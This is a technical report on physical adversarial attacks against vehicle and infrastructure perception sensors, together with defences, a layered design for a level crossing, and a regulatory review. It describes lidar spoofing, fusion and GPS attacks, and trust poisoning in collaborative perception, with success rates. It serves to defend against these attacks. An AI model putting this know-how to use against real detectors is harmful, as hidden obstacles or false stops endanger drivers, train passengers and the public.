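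The method is much weaker against an attacker who waits for each genuine pulse before replying, because that attacker falls silent when the lidar does. If the sensor transmits continuously, the attacker has to notice the pause and switch off before the receiver takes its next sample. A receiver that samples too slowly will miss the leftover signal. Longer pauses give the defender more time but leave the vehicle without measurements. A camera that relies on daylight can't use this method because it has no transmission to pause.

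### Random timing and recognisable pulses

Instead of pausing, a lidar can vary the moment at which it fires. An attacker who tries to place a false point closer than their own position has to predict that moment. If the timing varies over a range *J*, the false distances spread over

*c* · *J* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A range of 100 nanoseconds would smear a phantom pedestrian over 15 metres. Random timing does little against an attacker who only wants to hide a real pedestrian.

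Pulse fingerprinting handles that case better. If the lidar sends pulses in a pattern and accepts only echoes that match, a random false pulse has to arrive within a narrow time window to complete the pattern. For a window of length *τ* and an average of *m* false pulses a second, the chance that one arrives in the window is about *m* · *τ*, as long as the product is small. An attacker who sends pulses ten times as fast might raise that chance from 1% to 10%, which partly overcomes the defence.

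This fits the stationary tests by Sato and colleagues, in which fingerprinting largely withstood a continuous stream of pulses but not faster, timed ones.

The vehicle's software can also reject false points after the lidar has accepted them. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports that its countermeasure SVF reduced the mean success rate of lidar spoofing to about 2.3%. This is a very good result for the attacks tested, but an attacker who designs pulses to evade SVF may succeed more often.

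### Why a second sensor may not help

Adding a second kind of sensor should help, since a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect the camera in the same way. How much it helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can deceive the camera in 20% of encounters and the lidar in 30%, independently, whether the aim is to hide an object or to add one.

| Rule for reporting an object | Attacker adds a phantom | Attacker hides a real object |
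|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect it | 6% | 44% |
| Either sensor is enough | 44% | 6% |

If a car accepts an object only when all its sensors detect it, phantoms are rare, but an attacker can make the car miss a real object by hiding it from one sensor. Accepting any single sensor's detection makes real objects harder to hide, but lets an attacker create a phantom by fooling one sensor. Real systems can do better than either rule because they also weigh confidence scores and earlier detections, but a single disagreement still doesn't show which sensor is wrong. If the car brakes whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one of them.

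Fusion of position estimates has a related problem. A common method weights each sensor by 1/*σ*², where *σ* is its expected error. Suppose a false satellite signal is 3 metres off, with an expected error of 0.5 metres, and the lidar's position is correct, with an expected error of 0.1 metres. The combined estimate moves by

3 × 4 / (4 + 100) ≈ 0.12 metres

On a road with few landmarks, the lidar's expected error might grow to 1 metre. The lidar's weight then falls from 100 to 1, and the same false signal moves the estimate by 2.4 metres.

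Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, attacked fusion-based localisation through GPS alone, without having to deceive every sensor at once. Their offline method for choosing the attack's parameters succeeded in over 80% of cases on average for both attack goals and took at most half a day.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), by Cao and colleagues, describes an attack that misleads both sensors with one solid object. The object's shape determines where laser pulses bounce off it and how light and shadow fall on it in a picture, so changing the shape affects both readings together, and the attacker needs no synchronised transmitters. According to a summary table by Khan and colleagues, the researchers assumed white-box knowledge and used KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and two simulation platforms.

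### What the survey of 48 studies found

Attacks like these are still a small part of the literature. In their April 2026 review, Khan and colleagues found that 41 of 48 studies examined attacks on the sensor's input, seven on later processing and six on fusion. The numbers add up to more than 48 because some attacks belong to several groups. Elsewhere they count seven papers on fusion attacks and note that several manipulate only one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests.

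Sixteen papers propose a defence that uses several sensors. Khan and colleagues object that teams often demonstrate an attack on one sensor and then recommend adding another without testing whether the combination would stop the attack. The objection is fair, but they describe the 16 papers inconsistently, in one place as recommending fusion as a defence and in another as offering defences against attacks on fusion itself. They also say that about 75% of the studies offer no defence or only a narrow one, but 32 of 48 is 67%.

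Khan and colleagues also propose an attack that would project an infrared pattern into the camera and false points into the lidar, so that both sensors show a pedestrian in the same place. They estimate that the two signals must arrive within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car travelling at 72 km/h moves one metre in 50 milliseconds, which is enough to visibly separate the two false pedestrians.

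Khan and colleagues tested their attack only in software, by pasting pictures of real pedestrians into KITTI images and adding artificial clusters of points to the matching lidar scans. The model reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. They present only this one result and give no success rate. They acknowledge that a physical attack would also have to get past the infrared filter on automotive cameras, avoid overexposing the image and time the lidar pulses correctly.

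A more serious problem is the choice of model. The paper calls PointPillars a fusion model, but its own background section lists the model among programs that detect objects from lidar points. If the experiment used the ordinary version, the pasted pedestrian had no influence on the result. The experiment would then show only that a lidar detector accepts points arranged like a person, and the claim about fusion would remain untested.

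### When honest vehicles disagree

Vehicles can also check each other's reports. In collaborative perception, connected vehicles share what their sensors detect, so one car can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. A dishonest participant could report false objects, so researchers have built checks that compare the reports and give less weight to a vehicle that disagrees with the others.

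Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, found a way to turn these checks against an honest vehicle. In their attack, TrustFlip, the attacker places an object on the road that one vehicle's lidar detector misses and the others detect. Every vehicle accurately reports what it detected, but the one that missed the object appears to be sending false data. Despite the word "poisoning" in the paper's title, the attack doesn't tamper with training data or shared messages.

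Let *D*(*α*) be 1 if the detector finds the object from angle *α* and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker wants

*D*(*α*) = 0 from the victim's angle, and *D*(*α*) = 1 from the other vehicles' angles

Hiding an object from the victim vehicle conflicts with keeping it visible to other vehicles, because they often see parts of the same surface. When the researchers optimised a simple box for both aims, the victim missed it 73.2% of the time, but the other vehicles detected it only 37.1% of the time. The researchers therefore started from three shapes that already look different from different sides: a car altered only at the rear, a normal car with a small panel behind it, and a hollow structure that laser pulses can pass through from behind but not from the side.

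The main tests used OPV2V, a simulated dataset with 430 scenes, each with ten frames and two to five connected vehicles. The researchers knew the detectors and the checks when they designed the objects. The table shows how often each check penalised the honest victim when the object had the most effective shape for the model listed.

| Check | Model | No attack | With the object | With the object and the proposed fix |
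|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | PointPillars | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MADE | AttFusion | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| LUCIA | Where2Comm | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| CAD | PointPillars | Not given | 50.8% | 0.5% |

The percentages measure different things. For MATE, the percentage is the share of ten-frame sequences that end with the victim's trust below a threshold. For MADE and LUCIA, it is a share of single frames. For CAD, it is the share of frames in which the check reports a conflict at the object's location, which does not by itself penalise the victim.

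Detection quality fell more modestly, with Liu and colleagues reporting a drop in average precision of up to 6.0 percentage points. The largest drop occurred with LUCIA and AttFusion, where the object barely changed how often the check penalised the victim (32.9% of frames instead of 31.7%), so most of that loss probably came from the object itself, not from lost trust. In the case with the 87.8% success rate, average precision fell by 4.2 points, from 87.1% to 83.0%.

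Another test measured how much a victim's data contribute by removing one vehicle from the collaboration in every frame. Average precision fell by between 4.8 and 10.6 points, depending on the model. The effect varies widely between scenes. Losing a vehicle matters most when it is the only one that can see a particular pedestrian, and an attacker can choose such a scene.

There is much less evidence from real lidars. The researchers built full-size versions of two starting shapes and scanned them on a closed road with everything stationary. The detector missed both from behind and found both from the side. The researchers made the optimised shapes only as 1:35 scale models. These tests support the idea that an object can look different from different sides, but they don't show that an attacker could keep it at the right angle in traffic. In simulation, heading errors of up to 10 degrees left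 the altered car's success rate against MATE at 85.7%, while the hollow structure's fell from 66.7% to 46.9%.

The proposed fix, TrustReflect, has each vehicle run the check on its own data before sharing them. The vehicle marks any suspicious area as uncertain, and the others ignore that area when they judge the vehicle's honesty. This reduced the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%, but MATE still penalised the victim in more than a quarter of the sequences. The objects were designed against the original checks, so an attacker who took TrustReflect into account might do better. A dishonest vehicle could also mark areas as uncertain to withhold data without losing trust, a problem that Liu and colleagues leave open.

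They describe a dilemma. ROBOSAC largely resisted TrustFlip because it compares whole scenes, and one missing object hardly changes the total. For the same reason, it may overlook a dishonest vehicle that invents or removes a single object. A low success rate for TrustFlip can therefore mean that a check is insensitive rather than good at identifying dishonest vehicles.

### Testing whether checks are independent

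A cross-check gives less protection when the sources it compares tend to fail together, and designers can measure how often they do. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an object in 100 of 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both should miss it in about 10 of the 1,000. If both miss it in 60, the second sensor adds much less protection than its own error rate suggests.

The number of trials matters too, because even if the sensors never fail together in 100 independent trials, the true rate of joint failure could be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. The trials also have to include objects designed to deceive both sensors, because failures that are independent for ordinary cars and pedestrians may not be independent for an object whose shape an attacker optimised against the whole system.

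Other checks depend on other assumptions, and each needs its own test:

| What the check assumes | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The earlier readings behind a prediction were genuine | Start the attack before the object comes into range, or increase the error slowly, and measure the largest undetected drift |
| The attacker can't react to a challenge in time | Measure detection against attackers with shorter and shorter reaction times, including one who replies only to genuine pulses |
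| Sensors share no hidden weak point | Disturb the common clock, power supply or alignment and see whether several readings go wrong together |
| Honest observers agree about the same object | Record how often the check penalises honest vehicles from different viewpoints, without an attack |

LUCIA does badly on the last of these tests. With no adversarial object on the road, it gave the designated honest vehicle less than a tenth of the fusion weight in about a third of OPV2V frames. An operator who used that score to identify attackers would often accuse honest vehicles.

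## Protecting perception in infrastructure

Unlike a carmaker, a railway or power company chooses the place where a sensor stands, knows what it normally records there, and may own the ground in front of it. But the sensor then stays in that place for years, which gives attackers time to study it.

### Four uses and what an error could do

Data from roadside cameras, radars and lidars is used to count vehicles, adjust traffic lights and sometimes warn automated vehicles about objects outside their view. An attacker who hides a queue from these sensors makes its drivers wait longer, and one who fakes a queue takes green time from real traffic. Such errors mostly cause delay, because signal controllers normally have a separate safeguard against conflicting green lights. They become dangerous when the sensor data is used to set how long pedestrians have to cross, or to signal to an approaching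 vehicle that a junction is clear.

On railways, sensors look for stranded vehicles and other obstacles on the track. A train travelling at speed *v* and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs a distance of

*v*² / (2 × 0.7)

to stop, or about 550 metres from 100 km/h. The detector therefore usually has to find a stranded car before the train driver could see it. Hiding the car could cause a collision, and a phantom car could stop trains for as long as the attacker keeps it up.

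At guarded sites, software checks camera images for people near a fence. If an attacker hides an intruder from the software, no alarm sounds. False detections can also help a burglar, because guards who have answered repeated false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one.

Inspection errors cause harm more slowly. Drones photograph power lines and bridges, and software flags images that seem to show damage. A missed crack may stay unrepaired until the next inspection, while a false detection sends out a repair crew unnecessarily. The attacker could be a saboteur or a contractor who wants to hide poor work.

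Few measurements come from real installations of these kinds. The closest attack study for guarded sites is a 2026 bench test in which Domeke and colleagues used pulsed light to darken a surveillance camera's picture. They didn't test whether software could still find a person in it. Pikoulis and colleagues tested a defence that removes patches, and it recovered 85.8% of successfully attacked pictures of people, although with an old detector.

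In June 2026, CEA-List announced that a structural monitoring system missed defects in a metal plate when an object lay on the plate. The nearest evidence for roadside sensors is a 2025 study of stationary lidars by Sato and colleagues, in which false pulses removed 96% to 100% of the points in a chosen area. Neither team attacked an installation in service.

The search for this report found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of attacks on railway obstacle detection or power-line inspection. This is only weak evidence that none exist, since specialised journals and suppliers' reports may well contain some. General reviews can easily miss them too. For example, *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) selected 101 studies using search terms for AI, attacks and industrial control systems, but no terms for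 cameras, lidar or images.

### When the sensor never moves

A fixed camera can learn what its view looks like when nothing is there. For each pixel, the software stores a usual brightness *μ* and a usual variation *σ*, and it reports a change when the current brightness *x* satisfies

|*x* − *μ*| > *k* · *σ*

for a chosen threshold *k*. This test detects an object without having to recognise it. A pattern that stops a neural network from identifying a car still doesn't look like empty track, so the attacker has to deceive two very different methods.

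The background changes with the light and the seasons, so the software usually updates it a little with every frame:

*μ* ← (1 − *α*) · *μ* + *α* · *x*

If *α* is 0.001 at 30 frames a second, a stranded car gradually becomes part of the background, and half the difference between it and the empty track disappears after 23 seconds. With an *α* of 0.000001, the same change takes more than six hours, but moving shadows will set off the test all day. A crossing could avoid the worst of these errors by updating the background only when other sensors indicate that the track is clear.

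Two fixed cameras with overlapping views can also check whether an object has height. If the software treats the top of a car as a point on the ground, it places that point too far away. The formula for the length of a lidar shadow also gives this error, which is 6.7 metres for a 1.5-metre-high car 20 metres from a 6-metre mast. A camera on the opposite side makes the same error in the other direction, so the two cameras give different positions for the car's roof. They give the same position for anything flat on the ground, so the check would expose the posters that Gupta and Passerone describe, which lie on the road and make camera-based detectors report objects that don't exist.

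Operators can also install reference targets, such as a panel with a known pattern or a post at an exactly measured distance. If the panel's pattern isn't visible in the camera image, something is degrading the image, such as fog, dirt or an attacker's light. If a lidar suddenly measures 29 metres to a post that is 31.4 metres away, the lidar is receiving false echoes or has moved. But a target only reveals interference that affects its own part of the view, so an attacker can remove lidar points from an area without targets and leave the target measurements correct.

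The target could also be a lamp that blinks in a secret, changing pattern. This would let operators challenge a daylight camera with an unpredictable signal, a test that otherwise works only for sensors with their own transmitter. Old footage would show the wrong pattern, and a printed backdrop covering the lamp would show no blinking at all. The test wouldn't detect a sticker placed elsewhere in the picture.

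The fixed position also helps the attacker. A pattern meant to fool a passing car has to work from many distances and angles, but one meant for a fixed camera may need to work from only one distance and angle. The distribution *Q* in expectation over transformation is then much narrower. An attacker with a laser also doesn't need equipment to track a moving target.

Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried on 50 nights would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

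Operators can best defend these systems by watching for failed attacks. For example, they should inspect a camera that was briefly dazzled on six nights in a month, even if no alarm followed.

Advice written for factories can be misleading when applied to infrastructure. ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest blog post for an industrial security alliance, states that an attacker "must touch your data pipeline or production line". That is roughly true in a factory, but a roadside camera looks at a public place, so an attacker may only need to stand in its view.

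### A layered design for one level crossing

The design below is a worked example for a railway crossing with full barriers and 100 trains a day. After the barriers close, sensors check the area between them, and the railway signal changes to green only if that area is clear. The design is not a railway standard, and its parts would need testing together.

| Layer | Attack it mainly addresses | What can still get through | Cost in availability |
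|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the surroundings | Posters, mirrors and reflective sheets near the crossing | Light or radio waves from outside railway land | Short closures for inspection and cleaning |
| Radar, lidar and cameras | Hiding a car from one type of sensor | Objects or signals designed to deceive all three | More false stops, as each sensor adds its own errors |
| Image and consistency checks | Patterns, dazzling, replayed video and implausible echoes | Attacks that stay within the checks' tolerances | False stops in fog, snow or low sun |
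| Safe state | Any attack that another layer has noticed | Attacks that no layer has noticed | A stopped train and a closed road at each false alarm |
| Human confirmation | Phantoms and patterns that fool only software | False video, if the person watches the same feed | A minute or more for each check |
| Preserved evidence | Repeated attacks and slow changes | The first attack | Almost none |

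To control the surroundings, the railway can first simplify the view by removing reflective surfaces, lighting the crossing evenly and forbidding parking where a vehicle could hide equipment. Staff should also inspect the crossing at night with a bright lamp, because Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that look harmless by day and affect the recognition of traffic signs only when headlights shine on them.

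The rule for combining the sensors matters more than their number. Suppose an attacker can hide a car from each of three sensors with a probability of 20%, and each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle at one train in 1,000. If all these errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Attacker hides a real car | False stops at 100 trains a day |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor can hold the signal at red | 0.8% | About nine a month |
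| Two sensors must agree before the signal stays red | 10.4% | About one in nine years |

The first rule is probably the better choice for a crossing, despite its false stops, if staff can resolve them quickly. The second rule might appeal to a busy railway, but it makes the attack 13 times as likely to succeed.

The sensors also have to be different enough that one attack can't fool them all. ISAGCA's post says that fooling two or three data sources at once is "exponentially harder" than fooling one, but this holds only if the sources fail independently. Gupta and Passerone report a physical patch that hid people from both visible-light and infrared detectors. A thermal camera therefore adds less protection to an ordinary camera than its different wavelength suggests. Pikoulis and colleagues report work on infrared as a fallback for attacked cameras, and any test of that fallback should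 include an object designed to deceive both kinds of camera. Radar differs more from an ordinary camera, though an attacker can deceive it with a transmitter.

Consistency checks work better with more time, which a rail crossing can allow but a moving car rarely can. In an outdoor test by Sato and colleagues, false pulses hid a parked car from a lidar detector with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. If that means the detector saw the car in about 2% of scans, a 30-second check at ten scans a second would still contain about six sightings. A crossing that held its signal at red after two sightings in the same place would probably stop the train, whereas a vehicle's tracking software might dismiss the sightings as noise.

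The GuardAI project, reported by Pikoulis and colleagues, also compares the outputs of two models on the same image. One model draws boxes around objects and the other labels every pixel, and a disagreement between them may reveal an attack. Certified masking could be another image check, since a crossing allows a few seconds for the extra computation. Signed frame numbers and times protect against replayed video.

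If the checks disagree, the signal stays red. This is the natural safe state, but it only works while the train can still stop. At 100 km/h, a train covers the last 550 metres in about 20 seconds if it doesn't brake, so detecting an obstacle after that point is too late to prevent a collision. Keeping the signal red can also be dangerous, because drivers who wait too long at closed barriers may try to go round them.

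The rule also makes it easy for an attacker to stop trains, since deceiving one sensor is enough. This objection is weaker than it seems, because anyone can already stop trains by leaving a shopping trolley on the crossing. But a laser is harder to find afterwards, and repeated false stops could tempt managers to loosen the rule.

A signaller can check the crossing on camera and release the train if an alarm is false. A sticker that fools software usually won't fool a person, but a replayed recording will, so the signaller should use a separate camera with its own link. If that camera is unavailable, the train driver can approach at walking pace and look. The signaller shouldn't be able to overrule a radar detection based on a dark or blurred picture.

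To preserve evidence, the system should keep the sensors' raw readings as well as the list of detected objects. Four cameras at 5 megabits a second each produce 216 gigabytes a day, or about 6.5 terabytes in 30 days, which is affordable. ISAGCA's post recommends storing raw frames on media that can't be changed later, with a record of the camera and software version. The railway can also use these records to test an improved detector on past attacks.

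### 518 false alarms a day

Rare errors become frequent in a large camera network. A site operator with 200 cameras at 30 frames a second processes

200 × 30 × 86,400 = 518.4 million frames a day

If the software raises one false alarm per million frames, the guards get about 518 alarms a day, or one every 2 minutes and 47 seconds. Checking them takes 4.3 hours at 30 seconds each.

Almost none of these alarms would be real. Suppose one intruder a month comes to the fence, and the software detects 99% of intruders. With 15,552 false alarms in 30 days, the share of real alarms is

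0.99 / (0.99 + 15,552) ≈ 0.00006

or about one in 15,700. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones for this reason. It also warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

Counting false frames exaggerates the number of alarms. A spider in front of the lens can cause false detections in thousands of consecutive frames, which the software can combine into one alarm. If the average disturbance lasts three seconds, or 90 frames, the 518 false frames amount to about six incidents a day. An operator should therefore ask a supplier for the number of false alarms per camera per month, measured over all seasons, rather than an error rate per frame.

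Requiring a detection to persist for several frames also removes many false alarms, but it does little against the spider and helps an attacker who can occasionally interrupt the detection.

Attack detectors add their own alarms. The patch removal method that did well on pictures of people spoiled the predictions for 1.0% of clean pictures. If it ran on every frame from the 200 cameras and failed at the same rate, it would spoil the predictions for more than 5 million frames a day. Running it only when another check finds something odd would be more sensible.

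A level crossing has an advantage here because it needs only one decision per train. Two hundred crossings with 100 trains a day each make 20,000 decisions a day, so one false alarm per million decisions would stop a train about once every 50 days. The rate assumed for the three-sensor design, about 3 in 1,000, would cause about 60 false stops a day. That would be a heavy burden for the signallers, so a railway would have to improve the sensors before it could use the cautious rule everywhere.

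### What CISA and its partners recommend

Official texts for infrastructure contain a good deal about poisoned data and compromised networks but little about deceived sensors. The voluntary December 2025 principles, issued by nine agencies in seven countries, cover operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

CISA and its partners define security as protecting properties such as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. They use safety to mean that the equipment doesn't harm people or property. An attack that hides a car on a crossing fits neither definition neatly, because there is an attacker but no breach of an information system. The principles mention "adversarial inputs" among the attacks that operators should include in their threat models, but don't say that such an input could be an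 object or a beam of light.

They also recommend MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, which has an entry for physical access to the place where a system collects its data. An operator who follows that reference will therefore come across physical attacks, while one who follows the reference to the May 2025 data-security guidance may not.

Much of the practical advice from CISA and its partners would still help. They want staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including human senses. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control, limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and keep timestamped logs of inputs and outputs. These measures resemble several layers of the crossing design, although the agencies recommend them mainly to guard against unreliable AI.

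### Article 15 and its new dates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* page names data poisoning and, separately, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The wording seems to cover altered physical objects because it doesn't distinguish between digital and physical inputs.

False lidar points fit that phrase less well, because the model may process them correctly. They probably still fall under the article's broader duty to resist third parties who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its outputs. Another paragraph requires resilience to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans.

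*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates natural disturbances of a model's input from adversarial ones. The perception system at a crossing can't always make this distinction. For example, mud on a lens may be an accident or an attack, but the safe response is the same in both cases.

Whether Article 15 applies depends on how the system is used. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the high-risk category includes safety components used to manage road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, gives the example of AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights.

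Railways are missing from that list. Rail interoperability law is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly to products in that section. The law firm Cooley explains this for machinery, which a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved to the same section. Article 15 may therefore cover an obstacle detector that controls the road lights but not a similar one sold as railway signalling.

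Whether a system at a guarded site counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it uses biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude software that searches for objects without such data from the high-risk category for remote biometric identification. Their examples include a system that detects suspicious objects at stations and one that follows a person in a red scarf. A fence camera that only detects people probably isn't high-risk either, unless it counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

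Power-line inspection is harder to classify. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI function that only assists users isn't automatically high-risk if its failure endangers nobody. But a missed defect on a power line could endanger people. The European Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* shows that the guidelines were still a draft when consultation closed on 23 July 2026, so these boundaries may change.

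The Omnibus also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and from 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, according to Cooley. A public road authority should check whether the 2030 date covers new systems or only those already on the market.

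Existing designs may stay exempt for longer. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Infrastructure cameras often stay in service for a decade or more. The rule could discourage a supplier from fixing a weakness if the fix would count as a significant change.

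One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft European standard published in June, repeats the Act's wording on adversarial examples. It is meant to set objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure achieves its goal.

### Technical standards

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) requires developers and operators to make AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Its definition of an adversarial attack refers to "specially crafted inputs", which could include a printed pattern. But its example attacks for threat models are data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about the training data. An operator could work through those examples without considering that an attacker might alter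 the scene in front of a camera.

Two other documents apply to vehicles rather than fixed installations. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Its list of threats includes attacks on measurements, such as false satellite-positioning messages and the use of a magnet to manipulate a gearbox sensor, but not altered road signs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Its scope refers to inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but doesn't mention attackers.

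| Text | Force | Does it name physical deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Principles by CISA and partners | Voluntary | No; it mentions adversarial inputs in general |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | No, but its wording appears to include it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | No; its examples concern data and models |
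| UN Regulation 155 | Binding for vehicle approval where countries apply it | Partly: false positioning signals and a manipulated sensor |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Not in its scope |

An infrastructure owner can require physical tests in its purchase contracts without waiting for these texts to change. ISAGCA's post suggests placing known printed patterns in view during factory acceptance tests while varying the lighting, angle and speed. It also claims that field conditions can reduce a patch's success rate by up to 64%, so factory results may not match those in the field.

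The owner of a level crossing could repeat the test on site in fog, snow and low sun, and also while testers aim light and false lidar echoes at the sensors from public land. The supplier should report how many trains the system would have let through with a car on the track, and how many it would have stopped when the track was clear.
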